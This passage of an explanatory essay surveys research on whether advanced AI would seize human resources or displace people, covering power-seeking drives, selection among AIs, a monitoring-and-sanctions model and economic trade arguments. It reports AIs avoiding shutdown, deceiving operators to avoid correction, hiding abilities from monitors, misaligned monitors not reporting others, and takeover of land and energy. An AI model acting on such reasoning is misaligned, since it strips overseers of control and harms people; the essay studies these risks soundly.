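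The 2022 paper itself describes almost all of its assumptions as "contestable or conceivably avoidable", according to a Motherboard article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. The third assumption looks especially open to challenge, because designers have some influence over which explanations an AI finds natural.

### Two reasons to act against humans

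Cohen and Hutter's agent has reason to act against people both because they use energy it could use and because they might interfere with its camera. These motives often occur together, but an agent can have either one without the other.

Omohundro treats avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources as separate drives. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, points out that a robot that wants to play good chess should try not to be turned off, because then it would play no chess. This reasoning applies even if resources are not scarce. *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* also lists preventing an AI from being turned off separately from gaining control of the world, and describes both as useful for almost any aim.

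A hypothetical AI orbits the Sun and has more energy than it could ever use. If left alone, it would achieve 100 units of whatever it values. People on Earth have nothing it wants, but there is a 5% chance that they will shut it down before it achieves anything, an expected loss of 5 units. If disabling their computers and weapons removed that risk and reduced its total by only 1 unit, the AI would come out 4 units ahead. A second Sun wouldn't change this calculation. Cohen told Motherboard that competition is unavoidable when resources are finite, but that even with infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain" about what would happen.

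Plentiful resources could still weaken this motive. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that an AI could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one would matter less. An AI with energy to spare might find this easier than attacking anybody. Copies would help less if people could alter every copy's goals at once, or build a rival AI with different goals. The copies also need their own hardware and power, so on a crowded planet even an AI that only wanted to be safe could end up competing for resources.

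The two motives also change in different ways as humans become weaker. People who can't switch an AI off, reprogram it or build a rival to it are no threat, so it has no need to disarm them further. But their land is just as useful to the AI as before, and easier to take because they are less able to defend it.

Worry about interference and desire for resources also differ in what would satisfy them. An AI worried about interference could stop once it had taken people's weapons and data centres, and people might go on farming. An AI that wanted the farmland would have no reason to stop there. But worry about interference can arise much earlier, since people are most able to shut an AI down while it still depends on them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an AI whose operators misspecified its goal. It could have an incentive to deceive them so that they don't correct the mistake, even if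 it has no use for anything they own.

The formal results mostly concern the first motive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the agent as outside the regions it acts on, so nobody in region h can turn it off. They suggest a workaround in which the agent can no longer act if certain regions enter certain states, but they consider it crude.

### The cost of seizure and the goals of real AIs

The theorems describe what an agent would do if taking resources from humans yielded more than it used up, but they don't show that it would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it probably would, because people have so readily extracted a surplus from the Earth. But people extracted most of that surplus from forests, soil and coal seams, which can't fight back. An AI would face eight billion people with armies, and the fighting might destroy the power stations and factories it wanted. Other AIs might also side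 with the humans. The model can include other AIs only by assuming that the agent knows how they will respond.

Cohen and his coauthors deal with the losses a fight could bring mainly by assuming that an advanced agent would win. That may be true of an agent far beyond human abilities, but it is much less obvious for one that is somewhat better than people at most things. An AI unsure of winning would have a reason to keep trading with humans. An AI that expected to become stronger could also put off a fight until it would lose little by fighting.

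The other gap concerns goals. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions and moves for which its designers defined it. With more computing power, the program would search further through those positions, but it wouldn't rob banks to pay for hardware, because robbing a bank isn't one of those moves.

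This is a good objection to worrying about an ordinary chess program, but it is less convincing against Omohundro's robot, which can act in the world and predict the results. An AI that can write software, send emails and spend money has far more options than a chess program, and some of them would get it more computing power. Whether it would take those actions depends on what its training has led it to pursue.

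The agent in the theorems also knows the result of every strategy and always finds the best one, which no real AI could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that practical systems have to rely on shortcuts, and that their model doesn't predict when such a system would start to seize resources. They expect a sufficiently powerful one to do so if it could work out how.

Similarly, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe, because human preferences are too complex to write down. They also note that most known cases of AIs exploiting a badly specified objective have been harmless, and that people can typically modify the objective afterwards. An AI that wanted to keep its current goal would have a reason to prevent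 such changes.

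## How competition could displace humans without any AI seeking it

When the Abilene data centre hired electricians away from local builders, nobody involved wanted fewer houses. Some researchers think people could lose their work, and then their land and energy, in much the same way. They argue that competition between AI systems, or between the companies and governments that use them, would be enough to cause this, even without an AI that wants power like the ones Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

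### Which AI systems spread

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will evolve much as animals do, with bad results for people. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

1. Variation: individuals differ from one another.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some kinds spread faster than others.

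AI seems to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies give their systems different goals and limits to suit different jobs. Developers build new models out of old ones, or reuse data and training methods that worked. Customers buy more of some systems than of others. Web browsers evolved in a similar way, without genes. Google's Chrome did so well that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and eventually built its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

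Competition could spread harmful traits among AIs even if none of them wants to survive. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it will usually earn more and rivals will copy it. A company is also less likely to switch off an AI that its daily operations rely on than one it can easily do without.

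Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, even though it isn't thinking about its genes. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless can be too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives the example of an AI that helps people build cleverer AIs that are harder to understand. Everyone may be pleased with the help, but people end up with less control.

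Suppose two versions of an AI run factories and reinvest the output they keep. The first leaves a tenth of its output to people and grows by a factor of 1.8 in each round of investment. The second leaves people nothing and doubles each round. Even if the first starts with 99% of the factories, the second overtakes it in round 44. Both keep growing and neither attacks anyone, but the second can pay more and more for land.

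Animals often cooperate, usually because they are related or return each other's favours. Hendrycks doubts that either would help people much, because humans are not related to AIs and would have few favours to offer one that was far more capable. A mixed team of humans and AIs might beat a team of AIs alone for a while, but he suggests that including humans would eventually stop helping.

He thinks selection among AIs is almost certain but is unsure how strong it would be. It would be strong if AIs changed quickly, varied a lot or competed fiercely, as they might in a war. He imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but are certain they would lose the war without them. Those commanders might well use the weapons despite the risk.

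### How strong the sanctions must be

Mohseni works out when punishment would be enough to stop competition from displacing humans. In his model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share *x*, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *s* of its resources. The *expected sanction* is *s* times *q*.

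An aligned variant therefore keeps 1 − *x*, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − *sq* on average. Misaligned variants spread if *sq* is smaller than *x*, because they then lose less to sanctions on average than aligned variants give away. If *x* is 0.1, *s* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the expected sanction *sq* is 0.3. Aligned variants keep 0.9 and misaligned ones keep 0.7, so the misaligned ones die out.

But people might need AIs to do the monitoring, and misaligned monitors might not report anybody. Let *z* be the misaligned share of the population. If only the aligned monitors do their job, the chance of detection falls to *q*(1 − *z*). The two kinds of variant then grow equally fast when *sq*(1 − *z*) = *x*, which gives a tipping point:

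z = 1 − x/(sq) = 1 − 0.1/(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67

| Misaligned share of AIs | Chance of detection | Expected sanction | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.24 | Die out |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | Die out |
| 67% | 0.20 | 0.10 | Hold steady |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.06 | Take over |

The tipping point falls quickly from two-thirds if the monitors get worse. It is a third when *q* is 0.3, and at 0.2 there is no margin left. Mohseni suggests that detection could get worse as AIs become more capable, since they have a motive to hide their abilities from people who might halt them. Policing must also be stricter if aligned AIs leave more for people. If they left people 30% of resources instead of 10%, the original sanctions would only just cancel out the advantage of leaving nothing.

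A few very generous AIs couldn't make up for the rest, either. They would grow more slowly than AIs that kept everything, so their share of resources would shrink over time.

Mohseni also simulated a transition in which AI gradually becomes more capable and stops needing humans. Four-fifths of the AI variants started with an alignment of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 1% started with none. The average human fell below the pre-AI baseline three-quarters of the way through the transition when the mix of variants was fixed, and less than a third of the way through when selection was fast. The timing isn't a forecast, because it depends on numbers he chose for illustration, but the fall came earlier each time selection was faster.

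The assumption that variants grow in proportion to what they keep doesn't fit today's AI models very well. These models own nothing and spread because people pay to use them, so a model that gave its customers nothing would soon lose them. The assumption would fit better in an economy where AI-run firms sold mainly to one another and could grow without having to satisfy human customers.

### Breeding AIs instead of letting them evolve

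In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that people decide which AIs get copied. They accept that AI could meet Lewontin's three conditions, but consider these a bare minimum. Evolution in the wild mostly works through small, unplanned changes that parents pass on to their offspring. AI developers make large changes on purpose, can partly predict the effects, and borrow ideas from their rivals. That makes the process more like domestication, in which breeders pick the traits they want, which could include obedience and a lack of aggression.

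In the Foresight Institute's recorded talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares this to breeding friendly dogs and says that even a fierce race between AI companies is unlikely to produce power-hungry AIs. Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, also expect AIs built for their own survival to remain uncommon, since they would be risky and of little use to anyone.

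A more recent paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), agrees, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, which produces the opposite of selfishness. It says that, if anything, AIs become sycophantic and tell users what they want to hear. But Hendrycks had cited the same tendency as a warning, because an AI that knows more than the people rating its answers can earn high ratings by merely seeming useful. Sycophancy is very different from wanting resources that people need, but it does suggest that selection produces the behavior developers reward, which may not be the behavior they intended.

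Retiring a bad AI counts as a sanction in Mohseni's model, so the domestication reply works if developers retire bad AIs often enough to make *sq* larger than *x*. They probably will if they can see the bad behaviour, lose money because of it and control which systems get copied. Aviation, one of Boudry and Friederich's comparisons, shows that competition can be compatible with safety. Hendrycks reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades under strict regulation. Airlines compete hard, but they also want to avoid crashes, which everybody hears about. Hendrycks adds that regulators learned many of their rules from accidents, which would be a bad way to learn about AIs that might take control.

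Unless a government steps in, market pressure can favour an AI that leaves less for people who aren't its customers. Yang and Zhai describe an AI deciding whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. If its designers built it to maximise short-term revenue, it would probably choose the station. Its owner would have no complaint, because the AI did its job. The people who used to sit on the grass don't buy the AI, so they can't punish its developer by going elsewhere. A developer with scruples could withdraw the product, but might lose the contract to a competitor.

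The reply would fail completely if AIs chose and copied their own successors. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be a grave danger. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as much as in biology. He takes the argument from natural selection more seriously than Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which he calls "weak and speculative" in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He largely agrees with Hendrycks about how blind selection would affect AIs, but they disagree about whether AIs will be subject to it.

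### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if every AI does what its owner asks. They worry that AI owners and governments, which have served people partly because they needed them, would have less reason to do so if AI could replace people.

People influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but also just by being necessary. A coffee company has to pay its workers and please its customers, most of whom can buy coffee because they earn wages too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Ideas have also depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with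 them. AIs could keep spreading a belief even if it was ruinous for humans.

Governments need their citizens, but that need could disappear. A government that raises 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages has a financial reason to build schools, even if its officials don't care about children. Educated workers earn more and pay more tax, so a new school eventually pays for itself. The government also relies on most people paying their taxes without being forced to, and on police officers and soldiers who might refuse to fire on their neighbours.

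Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than most workers, and firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't. Tax revenue from wages falls to 10 units, but taxes on AI companies bring in 190, so the government collects twice as much as before. Fewer young people train for skilled work because they expect machines to do it soon, which makes employers even more eager to automate.

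The government could use its new wealth to pay everyone an income, and for a while people might live better than ever. But they would then depend on the government for money, and it would have lost one of its main reasons to listen to them because it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since redistribution solves the economic problem by asking more of the state.

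In this scenario, a government minister has to choose between a school and a power line to a data centre, and only the power line will pay for itself. Rival countries are building power lines as fast as they can, and AI companies spend some of their profits lobbying for more. Citizens can still vote and protest, but AI advisers draft most of the laws, and police use AI surveillance to stop protests before they start. The government has also replaced its soldiers, who could refuse orders, with machines that don't.

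Eventually AI companies bid for farmland and electricity too, and the price of food rises faster than the income people receive. The government could raise the income or block the sales, but either would cost it money, and it no longer loses much if people are unhappy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people are comfortable but have little say, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. This imaginary country has moved from the first to the second without any AI disobeying an instruction.

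The best evidence for this story comes from *rentier states*, which live largely on revenue from sources such as oil. States that depend little on taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But even oil states need people to staff their ministries and armies, so they don't show what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

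The step from comfort to hunger seems the least certain. Voters in a country that has just doubled its revenue could demand strong protections while the soldiers are still human, and feeding everyone would take only a small part of the budget. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies with growing economic power will use it to influence politics and culture, making it harder for voters to organise. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how quickly it would happen, and a lot depends on whether voters win protections before companies gain that influence.

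*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and another gradual scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while the imaginary country still got half its revenue from wages, the school would still be a good investment and a general strike would still hurt. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a sudden leap in AI capabilities, but automation must continue until very little depends on human work.

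## The case that a stronger AI would still trade with humans

People often pay others to do work they could do better themselves. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith argues that people might likewise still have well-paid work even if an AI were better at every task, because the AI would be more valuable doing other things.

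Economists call this principle *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than somebody else would, even if she is worse at it. Her *opportunity cost* is what she gives up, the most valuable other thing she could have done with the time.

### Programs and meals

Suppose an AI with a robot kitchen can write 100 programs or cook 50 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 program or cook 2 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two programs for every meal it cooks, because it could have written them in that time. The person gives up only half a program per meal.

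Suppose they swap one program for one meal. The AI gives up one program for a meal, instead of the two it could write in the time it takes to cook one. The person gives up one meal for a program, instead of the two she could cook in the time it takes her to write one. In an eight-hour day she can cook 16 meals. Cooking them would take the AI about 19 minutes, in which it could write 32 programs. It gives her 16 of those and keeps the other 16, and she has twice as many programs as she could have written in a day. Both are better off at any exchange rate between half a program and two programs per meal.

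The AI hires her only because it can't cook and program at the same time. Smith thinks real AI would face a similar limit, because every use of it takes computing power, which is limited at any moment. In his example, an AI could create $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor could create $200. The patient should see the human, even though the AI is five times better at medicine, because the AI's hour is worth more in engineering.

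Technologists often tell Smith that he underestimates how cheap computing will get. He replies that cheap AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so using it to cook would mean giving up more value than ever.

Comparative advantage may keep people in work, but as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, it doesn't establish what the work would pay, how many jobs there would be or who would get the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no law of economics keeps wages above what a person needs to live.

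### The cook's upkeep

So far the example has left out the energy needed to keep the cook alive. Suppose that her upkeep for a day, including the energy to grow her food and heat her home, takes as much energy as running the AI for half an hour. The AI could use that energy to cook 25 meals, while she cooks 16. The AI would also do better without her if it wanted programs instead of meals, because her cooking frees enough of its time to write 32 programs, but her energy would let it write 50.

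The human cook is worth feeding only if the energy she lives on would run the AI for less than about 19 minutes. She could stop being worth feeding without getting any worse at cooking. If engineers made the AI twice as efficient, it could use that energy to make 50 meals instead of 25.

But the AI also needs chips to use the energy. If every chip is already running day and night, the AI can't cook more meals with extra energy, so her 16 meals add to what it would otherwise have. It should feed her if chips are scarce and use the energy itself if energy is scarce.

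Smith makes this exception himself. Cars replaced horses even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things. By his account, this happened because horses took up urban land and people's time, which had become worth more in other uses, and not because of food, which was getting cheaper. People and AI both need energy, and Smith writes that if energy were the only limit on AI, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He mentions a milder precedent on the Colorado River, where farming businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

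In a 2026 introduction to the essay, Smith says that the real economic danger is AI taking so much land and energy that people don't have enough. He wants laws to limit how much of each data centres can use. He also thinks chips will stay scarce, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive.

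That is reasonable evidence about chip-making so far, but a chip shortage doesn't rule out a power shortage. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* puts the power of a human body at 100 watts, so the Abilene data centre's 0.6 gigawatts would equal the power used by six million human bodies. This comparison is rough, because people can't eat electricity and they use far more energy than their bodies need. But the gas that runs a power station could instead be used to make fertiliser for growing food.

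The outcome also depends on who owns the energy. Suppose the cook owns a solar farm that supplies three times her upkeep each day. She can live on a third of it and sell the rest to the AI for up to 50 meals, without cooking at all. Her neighbour, who owns nothing, can offer only the 16 meals she can cook in exchange for her upkeep. The AI will pay up to 25 for the same energy, so it can outbid her and leave her hungry.

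*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people should fare better than horses did when engines replaced them, partly because people own the AIs, as horses never owned engines, and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. This is a good argument as long as the owners are human and can defend their property. Smith himself worries that AI might one day demand ownership of the data centres it runs on.

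### Wages when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what would happen to wages if machines could do everything. They divide all work into small tasks and suppose that machines learn to do the simplest ones first. Products need many tasks, so a worker becomes more valuable when machines take over the other tasks, provided there are enough machines.

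A simplified version shows why wages could then collapse. Building a car takes 100 one-hour tasks, so a worker without machines makes a hundredth of a car in an hour. Once plentiful machines can do 99 of the tasks, each hour of human work completes a whole car. The worker can ask for almost all of the car's value because nobody can finish it without her. Once machines can also do the last task, an hour of her work saves only one of the 100 machine-hours needed to build a car, so it is worth a hundredth of a car again.

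Korinek and Suh simulate full automation in 20 years and in 5. The economy grows up to about ten times as fast as under business as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. Wages can fall earlier if companies automate tasks faster than they build machines, because workers then crowd into the remaining jobs. But if enough of the hardest tasks can't be automated, wages may rise forever.

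Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, people as a group earn at least as much after full automation as they did before it. He reasons that some workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they used to. If that would raise total output, a competitive economy would already be doing it, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much.

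The two results are compatible, because Restrepo starts from an economy in which computers do none of the work. The car worker also ends up earning what she did before there were any machines. But machines already raise many people's wages today, so wages could fall far below their present level without contradicting Restrepo's result.

Restrepo values human work by the computing power it saves. An hour of the cook's time saves the AI 2.4 minutes if she cooks and 36 seconds if she writes programs. So she cooks, and her hourly wage is worth 2.4 minutes of the AI's time. She can't charge more, because her customers would switch to the AI.

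Suppose a hundred such cooks each work eight hours a day. Together they save 32 hours of AI time. If AI systems run for 32 hours a day in total, the cooks earn half of all income. If the owners build a hundred times as many systems, the cooks' wages may stay the same, but their share of income falls to about 1%. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero. He suggests either paying everyone an income or treating computing power as a public resource.

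Restrepo also disagrees with Smith about how valuable an hour of AI time would be. Smith expects its value to keep rising as society gets richer, which would raise the cook's wage too. In Restrepo's basic model, each extra unit of computing power is less useful than the last, until its value levels off. Smith's prediction is more plausible if AI also speeds up invention. Korinek and Suh find that faster invention would raise wages along with the returns on everything else.

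Restrepo's AI cooks as well as writes programs, because a growing economy needs more of both and people can cook only so many meals. A meal then trades for two programs, which is what the AI would give up to cook one itself. That is a good price for a human cook, but the AI gains nothing from buying her meals. Restrepo writes of that world that "we would not be missed." This weakens the argument that AI would protect people for the sake of trade.

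Restrepo's guarantee for wages no longer holds if land or energy is also scarce, because the AI-free zone would have to outbid AI companies for both. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce minerals could make wages fall further. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and that wages and rents combined would still rise. He says that people own the land, just as they own their labour. That is true of people on average, but some own no land.

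### Customers who prefer people

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has claimed that people will keep preferring other people to machines. A patient might want a human nurse even if a robot were more skilled, and few fans would pay to watch machines play tennis. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

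Restrepo doubts the preference is that strong. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. He is probably right about medicine, since patients mostly want to get well. But tennis fans pay to see what a person can do, which a machine can't show them even if it plays better.

However, people's demand for human workers can only redistribute income that people already have. A hairdresser whose customers own solar farms could do very well. If AI companies had outbid everybody in town for energy, her customers might still prefer her to a robot, but they wouldn't be able to pay her. To get energy from an AI that had no preference for human workers, people would need to sell it something it wanted.

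### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some optimists share Tipler's view that resources are so plentiful that a superintelligence would leave people alone. Yudkowsky replies that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson shell) could spare the Earth only by leaving a hole for the light to pass through.

The hole would be tiny. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts this fraction of the Sun's light:

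πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford to. Similarly, an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to give up even a tiny part of its income for them.

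People could offer the AI something in exchange for the Earth's sunlight, which Yudkowsky likens to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the biscuit more than the money, he has no reason to buy it if he can get one for less elsewhere. So people would have to use the light to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make from the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. He adds that Europeans often did better by taking Native Americans' land than by trading for their labour.

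The argument is strong against the claim that abundance alone would keep people safe. It doesn't show that an AI would take the sunlight if it cared about people even a little. By Yudkowsky's figures, 800 gigawatts would power every human body. That is less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the same share of the $77 would be a small fraction of a cent.

The $77 figure also applies only to an AI that has already surrounded the Sun. An AI confined to the Earth would give up far more of its income by sparing the places where people live, though people would also be better able to fight back.

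### Paying ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans sometimes say, "We don't trade with ants." Grace (2023) argues on the AI Impacts blog that this is because people can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them. Ants could otherwise do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or checking a wall for smoke.

She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day. That much sugar costs about $3, so $5 a day might be enough to attract them. She guesses that such a colony could carry off 70 grams a day, based on how quickly meat ants strip a carcass. That is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in America cost about $35 an hour, so the ants would be worth hiring if anyone could talk to them. This obstacle wouldn't stop an AI from hiring people, because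 it could talk to them.

Even creatures with no useful skills can trade by agreeing to get out of the way. If ants could understand an offer, they might leave a kitchen in return for a plate of honey in the garden. The owner wouldn't have to kill them, and the ants would get more food. An AI that wanted a building site might likewise spend less by paying the residents to leave than by fighting them, although they would then need somewhere else to live.

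Unlike the cook, Grace's ants do work that is worth more than their food, partly because they can reach places people can't. Grace concedes that humans may eventually have no such advantage over AI, though she suggests that they might keep some niche uses for a while. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the ant argument. In both, the weaker party's work has some value because the stronger party's time is valuable. The ant argument also has the same gap as the paper, because the ants' employer doesn't want their food for itself.

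### Thompson's four cases

A strong enough AI could steal instead of trading. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks when it would choose not to steal. His AI makes paperclips, wants zinc that people own, and gives human welfare no weight. He describes four situations, using ideas economists developed to explain why kings and bandits don't always take everything. The numbers below are invented, but they follow his ranking of the outcomes.

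| Situation | AI's payoffs | Humans' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Steals unpunished 10; trades 6; steals and is punished −5 | Trade 5; punish theft −3; put up with it −8 |
| Humans can flee to rival AIs | Steals 10; skims 6; after people flee 2; trades 1 | Trade 5; skimmed −2; after fleeing −3; robbed −8 |
| One AI rules and nobody can leave | Steals 10; taxes 6; after ruining people 2; trades 1 | Trade 5; taxed −2; robbed −8 |
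| The AI has one chance to steal | Steals a large stock 10; trades 6; ignores people 3; steals a small stock 1 | Trade 5; ignored with a large stock 4; ignored with a small stock 1; robbed of a small stock −1; robbed of a large stock −8 |

When humans can punish the AI, perhaps by cutting off its electricity, it trades if it expects them to do so. Punishing a theft costs people 3 here and putting up with it costs them 8, so they will punish it. The AI would then end up with −5 instead of the 6 it gets from trading. If punishment cost people 12, they would let the theft go, and the AI would steal. (Fines work only if an AI has something to lose, which is one argument for giving AIs legal rights.)

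Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. Each AI can rob the people in its own area, but people can move to an area where the local AI takes less. An AI that steals everything gets 10 in the first period and 2 in each later one. If it only *skims*, taking little enough that people stay, it gets 6 in every period.

The choice depends on how patient the AI is. Let δ be the value it places today on one unit of income in the next period, so that a more patient AI has a higher δ. If S is the gain from stealing, T from skimming and s the income left after people flee, the AI skims when:

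T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

With the numbers in the table, δ must be at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. This protection assumes that people who leave take most of what the AI wants. They can take their skills and some of their machines but not their land, so an AI that wanted the land would benefit if they left.

In the third case, there is only one AI, or the rivals have agreed not to compete, so people have nowhere else to go. A patient enough AI still gains more by taxing people than by robbing them, because people who expect to lose everything will produce little. The condition is the same as before, except that T is now the tax. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a settled dictator may take less than a passing bandit. Thompson extends it to slavery, under which the AI would give its slaves food, education and medical care to the extent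 that these increased their output.

He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against training AIs to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers hope would make them less likely to seek power. A short-sighted AI that became powerful anyway would have less reason to leave people anything.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one opportunity to steal, so it doesn't care what people produce afterwards. If they fill a warehouse with zinc, it will take all of it. People can instead produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays first. Waiting reduces the value of the trade from 6 to 6β, where β measures the AI's patience. Ignoring people and doing something else is worth 3, so the AI pays in advance if β is at least 0.5. People keep their side of the bargain because the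 AI could otherwise take what they have.

Going by these payoffs, people do better in the last case than under the dictator, since the AI pays for the zinc instead of taxing it. Yet Thompson presents each case as worse for humanity than the one before. The dictator's subjects can't bargain by refusing to work, although Thompson relies on that threat in the last case. An AI strong enough to ignore every government might also force people to work, or take back what it had paid them. The payment would be safer if people could use it up straight away, as with food or medical treatment.

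Thompson argues that the AI would take everything only if people couldn't credibly punish it, they had nowhere to flee, and it was too impatient to care about what they could produce later.

### Whether human output is worth the resources

All four cases assume that people make something the AI wants and couldn't get more efficiently by using their resources itself. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote with comparative advantage, saying that a superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power would be more valuable in other work, such as designing spacecraft. This argument applies when chips are scarce, but it leaves out the resources needed to keep people alive. If the AI had chips to spare and wanted the energy people lived on, it could do better without them, as in the example of the cook.

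Thompson's model can include this possibility with one change. He assumes that the AI's income falls after it robs people, because they produce less. Suppose instead that its income is 2 per period for five periods, while it builds machines on the land it has taken, and 8 per period after that. The table compares each plan's total value to the AI.

| AI's patience (δ) | Tax people forever | Rob people and live on what they still produce | Rob people and replace them with machines |
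|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.7 | 17.0 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 48 | 136 |

The impatient AI robs people, as Thompson predicts, and the moderately patient one taxes them. But the most patient AI replaces them, because it is willing to wait for the machines. So patience protects people only if they remain more productive than whatever could replace them. An AI could do even better by collecting the tax while it built the machines elsewhere, then seizing the land when they were ready. This fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition that an agent trades only while it would gain less by seizing.

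Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't rely on people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them, and that if it harmed people by accident, such as through pollution, they might pay it to stop. But an AI that doesn't need human labour could still want the land people live on. To keep it away, they would have to offer something it valued more than the land.

His conclusions hold up better for an AI that is short of chips and robots. Building machines that could replace people might take decades, or the machines might bring in only 5 a period, less than the tax. In either case, people would be worth keeping for a long time, even to an AI that didn't care about them.

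People could also deter the AI from seizing their land by making it lose more than it would gain. When δ is 0.95, the AI gains about 16 units by replacing people instead of taxing them, so it would go on taxing them if it would lose 17 units by seizing their land. If δ were 0.99, the gain would be about 173 units, so people would have to be able to do much more damage to deter a more patient AI.

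## What an AI must want for the competition argument to hold

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people who fear a power-hungry AI are attributing animal motives to machines. Humans want to dominate each other because their ancestors competed for food, mates and status. A machine without that history could be extremely intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. Mohseni reports that LeCun also expects AI systems to stay subservient, however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, cite Pinker for the similar objection that people control what AI systems are like because they create them.

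Omohundro and Bostrom could accept most of this. The chess robot has no urge to dominate anyone, but it still has a use for resources, so the competition argument holds even if Pinker and LeCun are right about evolution.

LeCun's claim that humans set the goals is harder to rely on, because developers often train an AI by rewarding good results, without specifying how it should get them. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to collect shields for protection, and kept collecting them in a world without monsters, where they were useless. An AI trained to run a business could conceivably come to pursue money in the same way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that such mistakes become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He adds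 that any current language model could explain what was wrong with the behavior, but a model that can explain a mistake may still make it.

So the competition argument needs only instrumental goals. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they make it:

1. Power would help with a wide range of goals.
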